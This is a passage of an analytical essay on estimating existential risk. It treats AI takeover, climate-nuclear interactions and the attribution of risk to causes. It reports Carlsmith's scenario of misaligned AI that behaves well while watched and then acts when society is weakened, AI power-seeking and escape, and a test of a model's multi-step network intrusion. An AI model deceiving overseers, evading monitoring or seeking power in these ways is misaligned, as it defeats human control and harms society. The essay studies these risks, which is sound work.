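A nuclear war and the famine after it are separate events, so Ord could give one probability for the war and another for what would follow. Forecasters who write about artificial intelligence often name a single event, "AI takeover", in which AI systems gain control of the world and people can't get it back. A takeover in this sense happens only if every human defence has failed, so the definition already largely settles whether it would be catastrophic.

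Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance this century that a company deploys a very capable system whose goals conflict with human interests. If it does, the system has a 20% chance of defeating everyone who tries to stop it, and a permanent takeover has a 95% chance of being an existential catastrophe. The existential risk is then 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.019. An analyst can split this product in more than one place:

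| Hazard | Probability of the hazard | Probability of catastrophe given the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment of the system | 10% | 19% |
| AI takeover | 2% | 95% |

Suppose that better computer security halves the system's chance of taking over. The existential risk falls to 0.0095 under either definition of the hazard. If the hazard is deployment, P(H) stays at 10% and P(X|H) falls from 19% to 9.5%. If the hazard is takeover, P(H) falls from 2% to 1% and P(X|H) stays at 95%. Someone who looked only at the unchanged 95% might miss this reduction and conclude that nothing can make humanity less vulnerable to AI.

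Both definitions are consistent with the general formula for P(X), but they don't allow the same comparisons. The 95% for AI takeover is conditional on every defence having failed, whereas Ord's 2% for full-scale nuclear war leaves open whether people survive and rebuild. Comparing the two figures directly would misleadingly make AI look almost fifty times as deadly. Defining the nuclear hazard as "a war from which civilisation never recovers" would raise its P(X|H) to 100%.

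### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives enough of his reasoning for readers to choose where the hazard starts. He considers what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. His argument has six premises about what will be true by 2070, and he gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

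| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Probability of reaching this point | Probability of catastrophe from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 24.7% |
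| Deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 38% |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

The third column is the product of Carlsmith's probabilities through that row, and the fourth is the product of those that remain. In every row the two multiply to about 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%. The same beliefs can therefore give a P(X|H) of 7.9%, 38% or 95%, depending on where one says the hazard begins. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that don't satisfy all six premises, such as a system that escapes before anyone deploys it.

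The premises about feasibility and incentives both concern how the hazard arises, because they cover the technology and people's reasons for building it. The premise about disempowerment is mainly about society's defences, because it depends on whether people can stop systems that are already doing enormous damage. The final premise is that a future without human control would be worth much less. This is partly a value judgement and concerns neither the hazard's origin nor society's defences, and Carlsmith says he hasn't thought about it very much.

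The premises in the middle are harder to classify. Carlsmith counts a system as aligned "in practice" if it won't seek power in the circumstances it will actually face, including monitoring, physical constraints and incentives to cooperate. The same software could therefore be aligned in a country where it is closely monitored and misaligned in one where it isn't, so calling a system misaligned can involve an assumption about society. To keep the hazard separate, an analyst would have to describe the system by its abilities and goals, and treat monitoring as part of the state of the world.

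A trillion dollars of damage is a starting point that is easier to see. Carlsmith compares it to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States around $16 trillion. An AI disaster of this size would leave most of the world's institutions working, so there would still be defences to study, though some would already have failed. Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that the damage stays below a trillion dollars, partly because he expects people to catch smaller failures first and learn from them.

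The next probability, a 40% chance of disempowerment, therefore applies to a world in which people saw smaller failures and didn't respond well enough. A forecaster who imagines today's governments facing a sudden trillion-dollar AI disaster is picturing a different and probably better prepared world, and is using P(s) instead of the formula's P(s|m). Carlsmith similarly warns that people may find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

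In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing the change gives only the new total. The total would reach 10% if he raised either the probability that safe systems are much harder to build or the probability of disempowerment from 40% to about 78%. The first change would mean that the technology is more dangerous than he had thought, and the second that people are worse at stopping it.

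A group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, considered the same premises in 2023. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three, at 80%, 90% and 58%, which multiply to 42% compared with his 21%. They were much more optimistic about the rest, at 25%, 5% and 40%, and put the overall risk at 1%, compared with his 5%. (Their six figures multiply to only 0.2%, because a group's typical answers to separate questions needn't multiply to its typical answer for the total.) They thought dangerous systems were twice as likely to be available as he did, but much less likely to lead to catastrophe, so their lower overall estimate didn't come from expecting safer technology. Their 5% for disempowerment, against his 40%, could reflect more confidence in human defences or a lower opinion of what the systems could do.

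The wording of a claim can also leave out society altogether. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to its own claims, one of which is that misaligned power-seeking will lead to permanent human disempowerment. It lists this claim under "existential consequences", next to the claim that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Readers have to remember for themselves that this "consequence" depends on what people do to prevent it.

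### The risk equation in AI research

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, apply the disaster researchers' expression to AI directly. In their version "hazard" means both how severe and how common the hazard is, and the multiplication signs, as in Liu and colleagues, show only that the factors interact. They divide AI safety research by the factor it reduces:

| Kind of research | What it is for | Factor it reduces |
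|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Making AI systems less prone to seek power, deceive people or pursue harmful goals | Hazard |
| Monitoring | Detecting misuse, hidden functions and unexpected goals | Exposure |
| Robustness | Withstanding attackers and unusual situations | Vulnerability |
| Systemic safety | Addressing wider problems, such as malicious uses of AI and poor collective judgement | All three |

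This gives researchers a reason to work on more than alignment, but the labels don't match those in the rest of disaster research. Cooke's village was vulnerable partly because it had no warning system. Hendrycks and Mazeika instead count detection as a way to reduce exposure, although an alarm doesn't put anyone out of reach of a hazard until somebody acts on it.

How robustness is classified also depends on what is under threat. If an AI system controls a power grid, making the system harder to sabotage makes the grid less vulnerable. If the AI system is itself the hazard, the same improvement could make it harder for people to stop. An analyst would have to specify whether the research reduces the vulnerability of the software, its operator or society.

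Hendrycks and Mazeika also list "speculative hazards". Some, such as deception and power-seeking, are things an AI system might do, but others are outcomes. "Enfeeblement" is a condition in which people have handed over so much to machines that humanity can no longer govern itself, and "value lock-in" occurs when technology entrenches the values of one powerful group. Either could itself be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent. Estimates of how likely each hazard is to cause such a catastrophe would therefore be close to 100% for these two and much lower for deception, but wouldn't show which hazard deserves more attention.

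An extended version of their equation divides the risk by people's ability to cope. Hendrycks and Mazeika think this ability might disappear once a powerful AI system is out of human control. They conclude that, since existential catastrophes are permanent, the equation makes the risk infinite. This result also comes from defining the event by its outcome. Nobody can recover from any existential catastrophe, including one caused by an asteroid, so dividing by zero would make every existential risk infinite, however improbable the event. Nor could the result be a probability, since a probability can't exceed 1. It would be more informative to estimate people's ability to cope at an earlier stage, when a system has begun to misbehave but hasn't yet escaped control.

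### Whether resilience would make a difference

In some accounts of AI catastrophe, resilience would make little difference. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes the usual account, which she calls "decisive". A superintelligent system acquires computing power, becomes more capable, and uses its new capabilities to acquire more. It reaches factories, energy grids and every other important part of society, and nothing slows it down. If this account is right, grain stores and well-run governments would not help, just as sturdy houses would not help against vacuum decay.

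Carlsmith argues that AI might be harder to contain than other dangerous technology because a power-seeking system would look for ways around people's efforts to stop it, and might be more intelligent than they are. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is difficult to clean up but does not try to spread.

He still thinks the outcome depends heavily on the state of the world, because a system can be better than humans without being able to do everything physics allows. It might be excellent at research but mediocre at persuasion. It would face human organisations rather than individuals, and they might have reliable AI systems of their own. Even if it were a skilled hacker, it would have to beat the computer security of its own time, which may be much better than today's. More computing power might require chips from factories that cost billions of dollars, and new weapons might require laboratories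 and experiments that people could notice. But copies of an AI system might coordinate better than any group of humans, and they wouldn't need food or be vulnerable to biological weapons.

Both views are compatible with the 1979 annex to the UNDRO report, which sets a magnitude x₁ above which everything exposed is lost, whatever its condition. People who think resilience is useless expect a misaligned system to be above x₁ when it first acts against humans, while those who think resilience is decisive expect it to be below x₁.

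How much preparation reduces P(X|H) depends on the proportion of misaligned systems that are fallible rather than vastly superior, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fallible system would cause catastrophe with a probability of 0.30 in a poorly prepared world and 0.05 in a well prepared one, while for a vastly superior system the probabilities would be 0.99 and 0.98. If nine in ten misaligned systems are fallible, preparation reduces P(X|H) from 0.37 to 0.14. If only one in ten is, preparation reduces it from 0.92 to 0.89. Two people could therefore agree on how much preparation would help against each kind of system but disagree about its overall benefit because they expect different proportions of each.

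How quickly AI improves would affect which case applies. If capabilities rise slowly, people are likely to meet fallible systems first and can strengthen their defences. As evidence that people do respond, Carlsmith cites nuclear accidents, after which countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power. But he also cites climate change, which governments still haven't solved decades after scientists agreed on the problem. If capabilities rise very fast, there may be no time to respond.

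A capable system could also choose when to act, much as a terrorist picks the weakest target. Carlsmith describes misaligned systems that behave well for a long time after deployment because the chance of getting caught is too high, then turn on people once some other crisis has weakened society. Good defences would then reduce P(H) as well as P(X|H), since the system might never find a good moment. But attacks would also tend to come when the world is fragile, so a forecaster who assumed average defences would underestimate P(X|H). A long period without incidents would be weaker evidence of safety than it would be for asteroids, whose timing doesn't depend on how vulnerable we are.

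### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh argues that researchers have neglected another route, which she calls accumulative. On this route, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until an event triggers an irreversible collapse. No single AI system has to be powerful enough to take over.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals can get into networks through household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another. Regional conflicts grow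 into larger wars.

An analyst who named the cyberattack as the hazard would have to estimate P(X|H) for the world of 2040, in which AI has already done much of the damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attack would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing permanent collapse in a healthy society and a 1 in 1,000 chance in the one Kasirzadeh describes. By weakening society beforehand, AI would have made the attack a hundred times as likely to cause permanent collapse. In the general formula, AI would affect P(s|m) as well as P(m), and an analyst who looked only for dangerous AI systems would miss AI's effect on the state of the world. The trigger needn't involve AI, since a volcanic eruption could strike the same weakened society. Deciding how much of the resulting risk to attribute to AI is then a problem of interacting hazards.

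Kasirzadeh's definition of an accumulative catastrophe has the same difficulty as "takeover" because it includes the outcome. In that definition, disruptions build up "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Forecasters could more usefully estimate how likely society is to reach a stated level of fragility, and then how likely a given shock would be to cause permanent collapse at that level.

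She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. Liu and colleagues made a similar reply about civilisations in general, but neither reply shows that a worldwide collapse would be permanent. Covid-19 disrupted almost every country, and most of what it interrupted resumed within a few years. Surveillance might support her case better than blackouts do, because a government that could detect all opposition might stay in power indefinitely. In her scenario, though, the blackouts and the wars that follow cause the final collapse.

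She also considers the objection that so many interacting effects are too complex to predict. She accepts that the complexity is real and replies that researchers should monitor and simulate it. That is a reasonable research programme, but until somebody carries it out, the accumulative route is plausible but has no probability estimate. There are published probabilities for the decisive route, though most of them are also judgements.

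### What capability tests measure

Researchers can't yet observe a takeover or an accumulative collapse, but they can test what AI systems are capable of. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* describes a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) of whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could break into a simulated company. The simulation has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

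The result is good evidence about the hazard. Before it, somebody could have argued that no AI system could carry out a long attack from start to finish without human help. The result is much weaker evidence about vulnerability, as AISI acknowledges. The simulated network had no active defenders, no defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alert. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

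Even ordinary defenders could greatly reduce the odds of success. If they had an independent 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps, the chance of getting through unnoticed would be 0.95³², or about 19%, and a success rate of 30% would fall to about 6%. With a 10% chance of detection at each step, it would fall to about 1%. The real effect could be smaller, because a model might take more care if alerts had consequences for it. The test couldn't show whether it would, because alerts had no consequences there.

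The result applies more directly to the many real companies with poor defences. To estimate the risk to society, an analyst would also need to know how many hospitals, banks and power stations have networks like the simulated one, how much damage an intruder could do in each, and how quickly engineers could restore service. The test also did not measure whether a model would attack without instructions. A criminal directing a capable model and a misaligned model acting on its own might use the same skills, but they are different hazards with different probabilities.

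A newer version of the model completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Every earlier model had failed. AISI is now building harder tests with active defences, which should provide better evidence about how well a defended network withstands attack, but not about how a city would cope with losing power.

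In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) tries to connect AI capabilities to the harm that might follow by mapping routes from a hazard through an event to its consequences. The dangers covered include cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Chin treats a model's capabilities as the hazard, partly because AI companies already assess capabilities in their safety frameworks, but concedes that this choice is somewhat subjective. For biological and similar weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

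This starts the hazard near the beginning of the causal chain, whereas "takeover" starts it near the end. Once a model with the relevant capabilities exists, P(H) is 1 and the estimate depends entirely on P(X|H). That one number would have to cover whether a malicious person gets access to the model, whether they manage to build and release a weapon, how far it spreads, and whether anyone can treat the victims. Chin draws these steps as flowcharts without probabilities, which show where people could intervene but not how much it would help. For a biological weapon, an analyst could instead start the hazard at the release of the pathogen. The model's contribution would then belong in P(H), where capability tests are useful evidence. Hospitals, vaccines and island refuges would belong in P(X|H), where public health specialists know more than AI specialists.

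## Interacting hazards: double counting and attributing risk to a cause

If a volcanic eruption struck a society that AI had already weakened, and the society never recovered, both AI and the eruption would have contributed to the catastrophe. Published lists of existential risk estimates usually have one row per hazard, so it is unclear which row should include it. Anyone who counts it in both rows and then adds them up will overestimate the total risk.

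Researchers have debated this mostly in connection with climate change. Few expect heat alone to end humanity's prospects, but many think a hotter world would be more dangerous in other ways. Ord calls such a condition a risk factor. *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, a page by ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after global disasters, also uses the term "threat multiplier" for a stressor that worsens other threats.

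One hazard can make another more likely, and can also make people more vulnerable to it. Karim Jebari describes both effects in a comment on Gideon Futerman's talk *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* (2022). He suggests that warming of more than about 3.5°C before 2100 could become a "universal stressor" that makes famines, wars and new diseases from animals more likely and leaves people with fewer resources to deal with them. For instance, a nuclear winter might spare some countries, but they could do less for refugees if climate change had already impoverished them.

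### Warming and nuclear war

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that severe warming raises the probability of nuclear war this century from 5% to 10%, because states quarrel over water and farmland. Suppose it also raises the probability of existential catastrophe given such a war from 1% to 3%, because food stores are lower and governments weaker. Warming causes no catastrophe directly, and there are no other hazards. The existential risk is then

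without warming: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

with warming: 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003

Warming doubles the likelihood of war and triples its deadliness, so the risk rises sixfold, from 0.0005 to 0.003. If warming made war more likely but no more deadly, the risk would be 0.001, an increase of 0.0005. If it made war more deadly but no more likely, the risk would be 0.0015, an increase of 0.001. These two increases add up to 0.0015, but the actual increase is 0.0025. The other 0.001 arises because the additional wars are also more deadly.

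Analysts can therefore easily underestimate a risk factor if they follow only one of its effects. An analyst who accounted for warming doubling the chance of war, but left the probability of catastrophe given war at 1%, would put the risk at 0.001, a third of the correct figure.

Two hazards together can also be less harmful than one might expect. Futerman studies proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. If people suddenly stopped doing this, the planet would warm very fast. The most likely reason for stopping is some other global catastrophe, so the two would probably happen together. But Futerman found it unclear that the combination would be worse if the other catastrophe were a nuclear war, and thought the cooling scheme would probably make the war's effects on the climate slightly milder. He concludes that we should not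 assume interacting hazards always increase the danger.

### Shares that add up to more than the whole

Suppose that severe warming is certain, so the risk is 0.003. Preventing the warming would remove 0.0025, or 83% of the risk, and preventing nuclear war would remove all of it. Both shares are correct, but they add up to 183% because the same 0.0025 is counted in each. Similarly, a villager killed by a weak wall in an earthquake would have lived if the wall had been strong or if the earthquake had not happened, so adding the lives each change would have saved gives two, although only one person died.

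Adding the shares of risk attributed to each cause can count the same catastrophe twice. An analyst might list a risk of 0.0025 "from climate change" and 0.003 "from nuclear war", and report a total of 0.0055. That is almost double the true risk of 0.003, because every catastrophe counted under climate change is a nuclear war that the second figure already includes.

Someone who wants rows that add up to the total needs a rule for dividing it, and several rules are possible:

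| Rule | Risk assigned to warming | Risk assigned to war |
|---|---|---|
| Assign each catastrophe to the last hazard before it | 0 | 0.003 |
| Assign to war only the risk that would exist without warming | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| Average what each adds over both possible orders | 0.00125 | 0.00175 |

The last rule is the Shapley value, a standard game-theory method for dividing a joint result. War adds 0.0005 if we introduce it before warming and 0.003 if after, an average of 0.00175. Warming adds nothing if it comes first and 0.0025 if it comes second.

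Depending on which of these rules is used, warming accounts for 0%, 83% or 42% of the same risk. No observation could show which share is correct, because people who choose different rules can agree about every probability in the example. Whichever rule they choose, the risk would be 0.0025 lower without warming. Adding that figure to the equivalent figure for war would count some of the risk twice.

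That answer also depends on how likely the warming is. If severe warming has a 10% chance, the risk is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.00075. Ruling out severe warming would then remove 0.00025, or a third of the risk. The share of risk attributable to severe warming is therefore 83% for somebody living in the hot world and 33% for somebody forecasting today.

Adding up the rows of Ord's table produces a milder form of double counting. The rows sum to about 19%, but his total is 1 in 6, or about 17%. Two hazards might each be severe enough to end humanity's prospects in the same century, but humanity can lose its prospects only once. If the causes were independent, allowing for this overlap would reduce the sum to about 18%, and rounding could explain the remaining difference.

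### What Ord's climate figure covers

Ord explained in a comment on Futerman's talk on 22 November 2022 that his 0.1% estimate for climate change is roughly the chance that humanity loses almost all its long-term potential because of a climate catastrophe. He thought the chance that climate change causes a deep collapse of civilisation was more like 1%, with humanity eventually recovering in most such cases. He also put climate change's contribution as a risk factor at "quite a bit higher than 0.1%", and considered it more of a risk factor than a direct risk.

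The first two figures differ mainly in whether they count collapses from which humanity recovers. If all of Ord's 0.1% comes from collapses of this kind, he must think about one in ten of them would be permanent.

Futerman had used a broader definition of existential risk, taken from Beard and colleagues, which covers human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and any major catastrophe commonly associated with either. Ord pointed out that his own figure would be higher on that definition. It would rise from 0.1% to at least 1% without any change in his beliefs about the climate or people. Some disagreement would remain, since Nuño Sempere, another commenter, thought 1% was too high for a deep collapse, although he conceded that one could read the last part of the broad definition generously.

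Warming can't contribute more through nuclear war than the entire existential risk from nuclear war, which Ord puts at 0.1%. This assumes that his figure already allows for a warmer world, as an overall forecast should. So if climate change contributes well over 0.1% in total, much of that probably has to come through the hazards he considers far more dangerous, chiefly AI and engineered pandemics. Ord does not discuss this consequence of his third claim, about the risk factor. A small effect on the risks from AI and pandemics would be enough. If warming were responsible for one hundredth of his 10% for AI, it would contribute 0.1 percentage points, as much as his whole estimate for nuclear war.

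Warming has such an effect only if resilience would help against a misaligned AI system. The commenter "titotal" argued that an AI system's attack would be more likely to fail in a peaceful world than in one weakened by conflict, famine and climate change. David Manheim replied that this would make no material difference against a highly superhuman system. If Manheim is right to expect such systems, the contribution Ord attributes to warming would have to come by another route.

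### Futerman's objection to "existential risk due to X"

Futerman's talk criticises what he calls the simple approach, in which researchers list hazards, treat them as more or less independent, and look for the largest. He thinks its division of risks into direct and indirect does not work. He imagines a nuclear war that leaves one survivor, who then trips over a rock and falls off a cliff, and asks whether the war or the rock was the direct cause of extinction. He admits the example is absurd, since one survivor could not have saved the species anyway.

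In his other, better example, a very deadly pandemic spreads through international trade. Governments restrict transport, and the restrictions combine with climate change to cause famines worldwide. Neither the pandemic nor climate change would have caused a collapse alone. Somebody filling in a table of hazards would have to attribute the collapse to one or the other, and either choice would be as arbitrary as a rule for dividing the 0.003.

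The day after Ord's comments, Halstead asked Futerman for an estimate. Futerman answered that he didn't think "existential risk due to X" really exists, but he still estimated that climate change raises the overall risk by between less than 0.01 and 2 percentage points. He put the overall risk between 0.01% and 10%, and added that he had little confidence in many methods of quantifying it.

The two halves of this answer are compatible because the objection applies to dividing the total risk among causes, while the range is for the difference that one cause makes, the quantity that was 0.0025 in the invented example. It would be more precise to say that no division of existential risk among its causes is uniquely correct. Climate change still increases the risk, but an estimate of the increase has to specify whether the comparison is with a world with no warming or one in which governments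 stop further warming now.

Futerman's range is wide enough to include both of Ord's figures, 0.1% and 1%, so their numbers don't show that they disagree about how dangerous climate change is. They differ more about method and how to use the word "existential". Futerman disagrees more substantially with Halstead, because Halstead doubts that climate change could cause even a collapse.

### Halstead's pathways

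John Halstead, who wrote a long report on climate change, traces the routes by which warming could lead to disaster. Some are direct, such as heat, lost harvests and rising seas. Others are indirect, such as migration, or civil conflict that leads to political instability and war between states. He concludes that climate change contributes very little to existential risk. He told Futerman that in 2016 he was more worried about it than the average researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but that reading the research on impacts and likely emissions changed his mind.

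In the discussion of Futerman's talk, Halstead cites economists who add up the effects of warming on agriculture, sea level and other things, and typically find that global income would be 1% to 5% lower than without climate change, but still higher than today. Futerman replies that these models work best close to present conditions and give little information about the extremes. An average loss is weak evidence about a rare catastrophe. If warming cost 4.9% of income in 999 cases out of 1,000 and destroyed the whole economy in the other, the average loss would still be about 5%.

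Halstead's argument about extreme warming is a better reply than the averages. Such warming now looks less likely than it once did, and researchers have studied the impacts of about 5°C at length. He estimates that current policies will lead to about 2.5°C of warming, with a 1% to 5% chance of reaching 4°C. He also finds no mechanism in that research that comes close to causing a catastrophe at 3°C or 4°C, even allowing for tipping points such as ice sheet collapse. A critic who thinks a rare catastrophe is possible should therefore describe how it would happen.

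Futerman also doubts Halstead's view that if the direct risks are low, the indirect ones will be low too. He is right that this does not follow logically, since warming in the invented example causes no catastrophe directly but is responsible for 83% of the risk. Halstead's view is more plausible as a rule of thumb, because warming that does little damage to harvests gives states less to fight over and leaves them better able to cope with a war.

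#### Whether the argument proves too much

Halstead's most interesting objection is that Futerman's reasoning "proves too much". He says many other problems have economic costs as large as those of climate change, including badly priced water, restrictions on immigration, antibiotic resistance, housing regulation and the war on drugs. If climate change adds between 0.01 and 1 percentage points to existential risk by setting off cascades (Halstead's version of Futerman's range), these problems should too. Total risk would then be so high that existential catastrophe was almost certain, and the world would be too fragile to have reached its present level of technology.

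Adding many contributions together to get an enormous total double counts the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that catastrophe requires ten bad conditions at once and has a 2% chance of happening. Fixing any one condition would remove the full 2 percentage points. The ten contributions add up to 20 points, but the risk is only 2%. Many problems could therefore each contribute a percentage point without making catastrophe likely. The objection still counts against anyone who thinks climate change is special, since the same reasoning would make housing policy a risk factor too. Futerman seems willing to accept something like this, because he considers systemic problems in general important.

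Halstead also asks why the weather disasters of 1980 didn't set off worldwide cascades, since the world was much poorer then and less able to adapt. Futerman answers that a heavily globalised economy has existed for less than a century, so nobody should expect to have seen a cascade yet if the chance of one is, say, 5% per century. At that rate, the chance of forty years without a cascade is about 98%, so the absence of cascades since 1980 is strong evidence only against frequent ones.

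The same difficulty affects another of Halstead's points, that deaths from weather disasters have fallen dramatically over about the last century. He takes this as strong evidence that societies have become more resilient. Arnscheidt and colleagues, who proposed the framework of hazards, vulnerabilities, amplification and latent risk, would expect the same fall for a different reason. In a connected world, regions can make up for one another's shortages, so small shocks do less harm, but a large failure can spread further. They compare this to a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all will. Fewer deaths from ordinary storms and droughts could therefore mean that the world is safer in every way, or that frequent small disasters have been replaced by a rare large one.

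Past collapses are not much more help. Futerman argues that climate change contributed to many of them, and that this should make us somewhat more worried. Halstead replies that those collapses were local, that most followed cooling rather than warming, and that they happened in societies where more than 90% of people worked in farming. Futerman sees collapse and extinction as a continuum, and suspects that Halstead does not. Someone who accepts the continuum will take an ancient local collapse as a small warning about extinction, while those who reject it will point out that humanity has survived every collapse so far.

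### The systemic argument

Cremer and Kemp (2024), who are also on Futerman's side, make a more general case in *Democratising Risk*. They reject Ord's distinction between direct risks and risk factors because it depends on speculation. They argue that a hazard counts as direct if somebody can tell a story in which it kills everybody within a few steps. Such a story is easier to tell about AI, where little evidence constrains it, than about climate change, where there is a great deal of evidence. They warn that researchers who look for the one hazard that could kill everybody will end up writing science fiction.

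They would ask how much a process or event increases the overall likelihood of human extinction in a given state of the world, and by what plausible pathways, instead of "Is this an existential risk?", which they consider the wrong question. This is a clear improvement, because the answer is a difference between two probabilities in a specified world. In the invented example, warming adds 0.0025 to the risk in a world with nuclear weapons and nothing in a world that has abolished them.

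Cremer and Kemp ask about extinction because they want to separate the study of catastrophes from judgements about which futures are worth having. Their question therefore leaves out a permanent collapse with survivors. The question would work just as well for existential catastrophe if people agreed on what that term covers.

They also argue that nobody understands society and the Earth well enough to distinguish existential catastrophes from lesser global ones, given that economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead. This is a reason to be very uncertain about which disasters humanity would recover from, but the distinction is still valid, because whether humanity recovers doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict it.

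*Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, applies this approach to warming. As Futerman summarises it, climate change could make food and water supplies fail and damage the economy at about the same time, and these harms could reinforce one another until the whole system fails. Futerman contrasts this with Ord's argument in *The Precipice* that a single catastrophe is more likely than two or more at once.

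Ord's premise is usually true, but it doesn't settle whether single or double disasters contribute more to existential risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two independent hazards each have a 1% chance of occurring in a century. Either alone would have a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and both together would have a 20% chance. The chance that exactly one occurs is about 2%, and the chance that both do is only 0.01%, yet each case contributes about 0.00002 to existential risk. If the second hazard instead has a 10% chance of occurring when the first does, while the overall chance of each stays at 1%, the double disaster has a 0.1% chance and contributes about 0.0002, which is more than 90% of the total. The result depends heavily on the assumed 20%, and nobody has measured a probability like that.

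In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim adds a reason why researchers might overlook such cases. Scenarios with one specific cause are easy to understand and imagine, so they attract more attention than a complicated series of failures. He argues that a certain type of complexity makes societies fragile, and that this fragility can itself be a source of catastrophic or even existential risk. Drawing on his work, Arnscheidt and colleagues write that growing complexity is often hard to reverse, because people lose the equipment and knowledge that simpler methods required. For example, a town that replaced its wells with a computer-controlled water supply might no longer have anyone who can dig a well.

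Arnscheidt and colleagues identify three trends that might be making the world more fragile in this way: closer connections between countries, less diversity, and greater reliance on technology that no individual fully understands. Air passengers rose from 2 to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019, for instance, and a few grain species, companies and countries increasingly dominate food production. They accept that these trends bring large benefits and protect against smaller disruptions. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so even if they are right about the trends, these could affect existential risk much less than the risk of global catastrophe.

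In their framework, vulnerability is a property of a system, while amplification is the process by which damage grows once a hazard strikes. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the world's dependence on one canal was a vulnerability, and the spread of delays that cost billions of dollars in trade was amplification. An analyst who scored both and multiplied the scores would count the dependence on the canal twice. Latent risk also overlaps with vulnerability. Climate change might slow humanity's recovery from some other disaster. In the invented example, this would be one reason the probability of catastrophe given war rises to 3%. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe latent risk as an interaction of hazards and vulnerabilities over time, but they find the separate term useful.

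### What a more complex model has to deliver

Ord accepts that both approaches have a place, but he prefers to start with the simplest model and add complexity only where it corrects a glaring fault. A complex model may be more accurate, he writes, but it is harder to use and understand, and it may fit noise in the data. A simple model can produce an insight that other people can check for themselves, whereas a complex one tends to improve the intuitions of those who have spent time with it. He is content to wait for supporters of complex models to produce important results.

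Martijn Klop is sympathetic to Futerman but worries that calls for "complexity" can become unfalsifiable, since hardly anyone would argue against them. He wants Futerman to use an actual method from complexity science, such as a simulation of many interacting agents or a network model, and show that it explains something other models don't or predicts something better than they do.

Haydn Belfield cites attention to vulnerability as one such result. His example comes from Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study how well island nations would cope with global disasters. New Zealand produces plenty of food, but it moves that food by road and has closed its only oil refinery. The refinery matters in any disaster that interrupts fuel imports, but someone listing hazards might never have noticed it.

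A government could act on this finding, but it hardly required a complex model, because anyone who asked what New Zealand's food supply depends on could have found it. It is better support for paying attention to vulnerability than for the view that the world is too complicated for simple analysis. The example of warming and war is also simple, with four probabilities and some multiplication, and it captures an interaction that lists of separate hazards tend to miss.

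More elaborate models would be useful where there are feedback loops. A war might destroy the institutions that limit warming, the extra warming might cause another war, and so on. The example doesn't include such loops, though one could extend it by repeating the calculation for each decade and updating the state of the world in between. Futerman attributes to Anders Sandberg a picture of existential risk as a network, with hazards that have few connections at the edge and closely connected ones at the centre. The simple approach works well for hazards at the edge but not for those at the centre. How much of the total risk lies near the centre is still unknown, and Futerman suspects that people's answers come from their basic assumptions.

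Futerman favours "foresight" exercises, in which experts write stories about how a crisis might unfold without attaching probabilities to them. Experts can discover overlooked weak points this way, but they can't tell whether a weak point adds 1 percentage point to existential risk or only 0.001. Futerman also argues that someone who claims a hazard won't cause an existential catastrophe needs more evidence than someone who claims it plausibly could. That seems right, because the second claim is much weaker, but a claim that weak gives little support to any particular estimate of the risk.

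### Whether existing estimates leave vulnerability out

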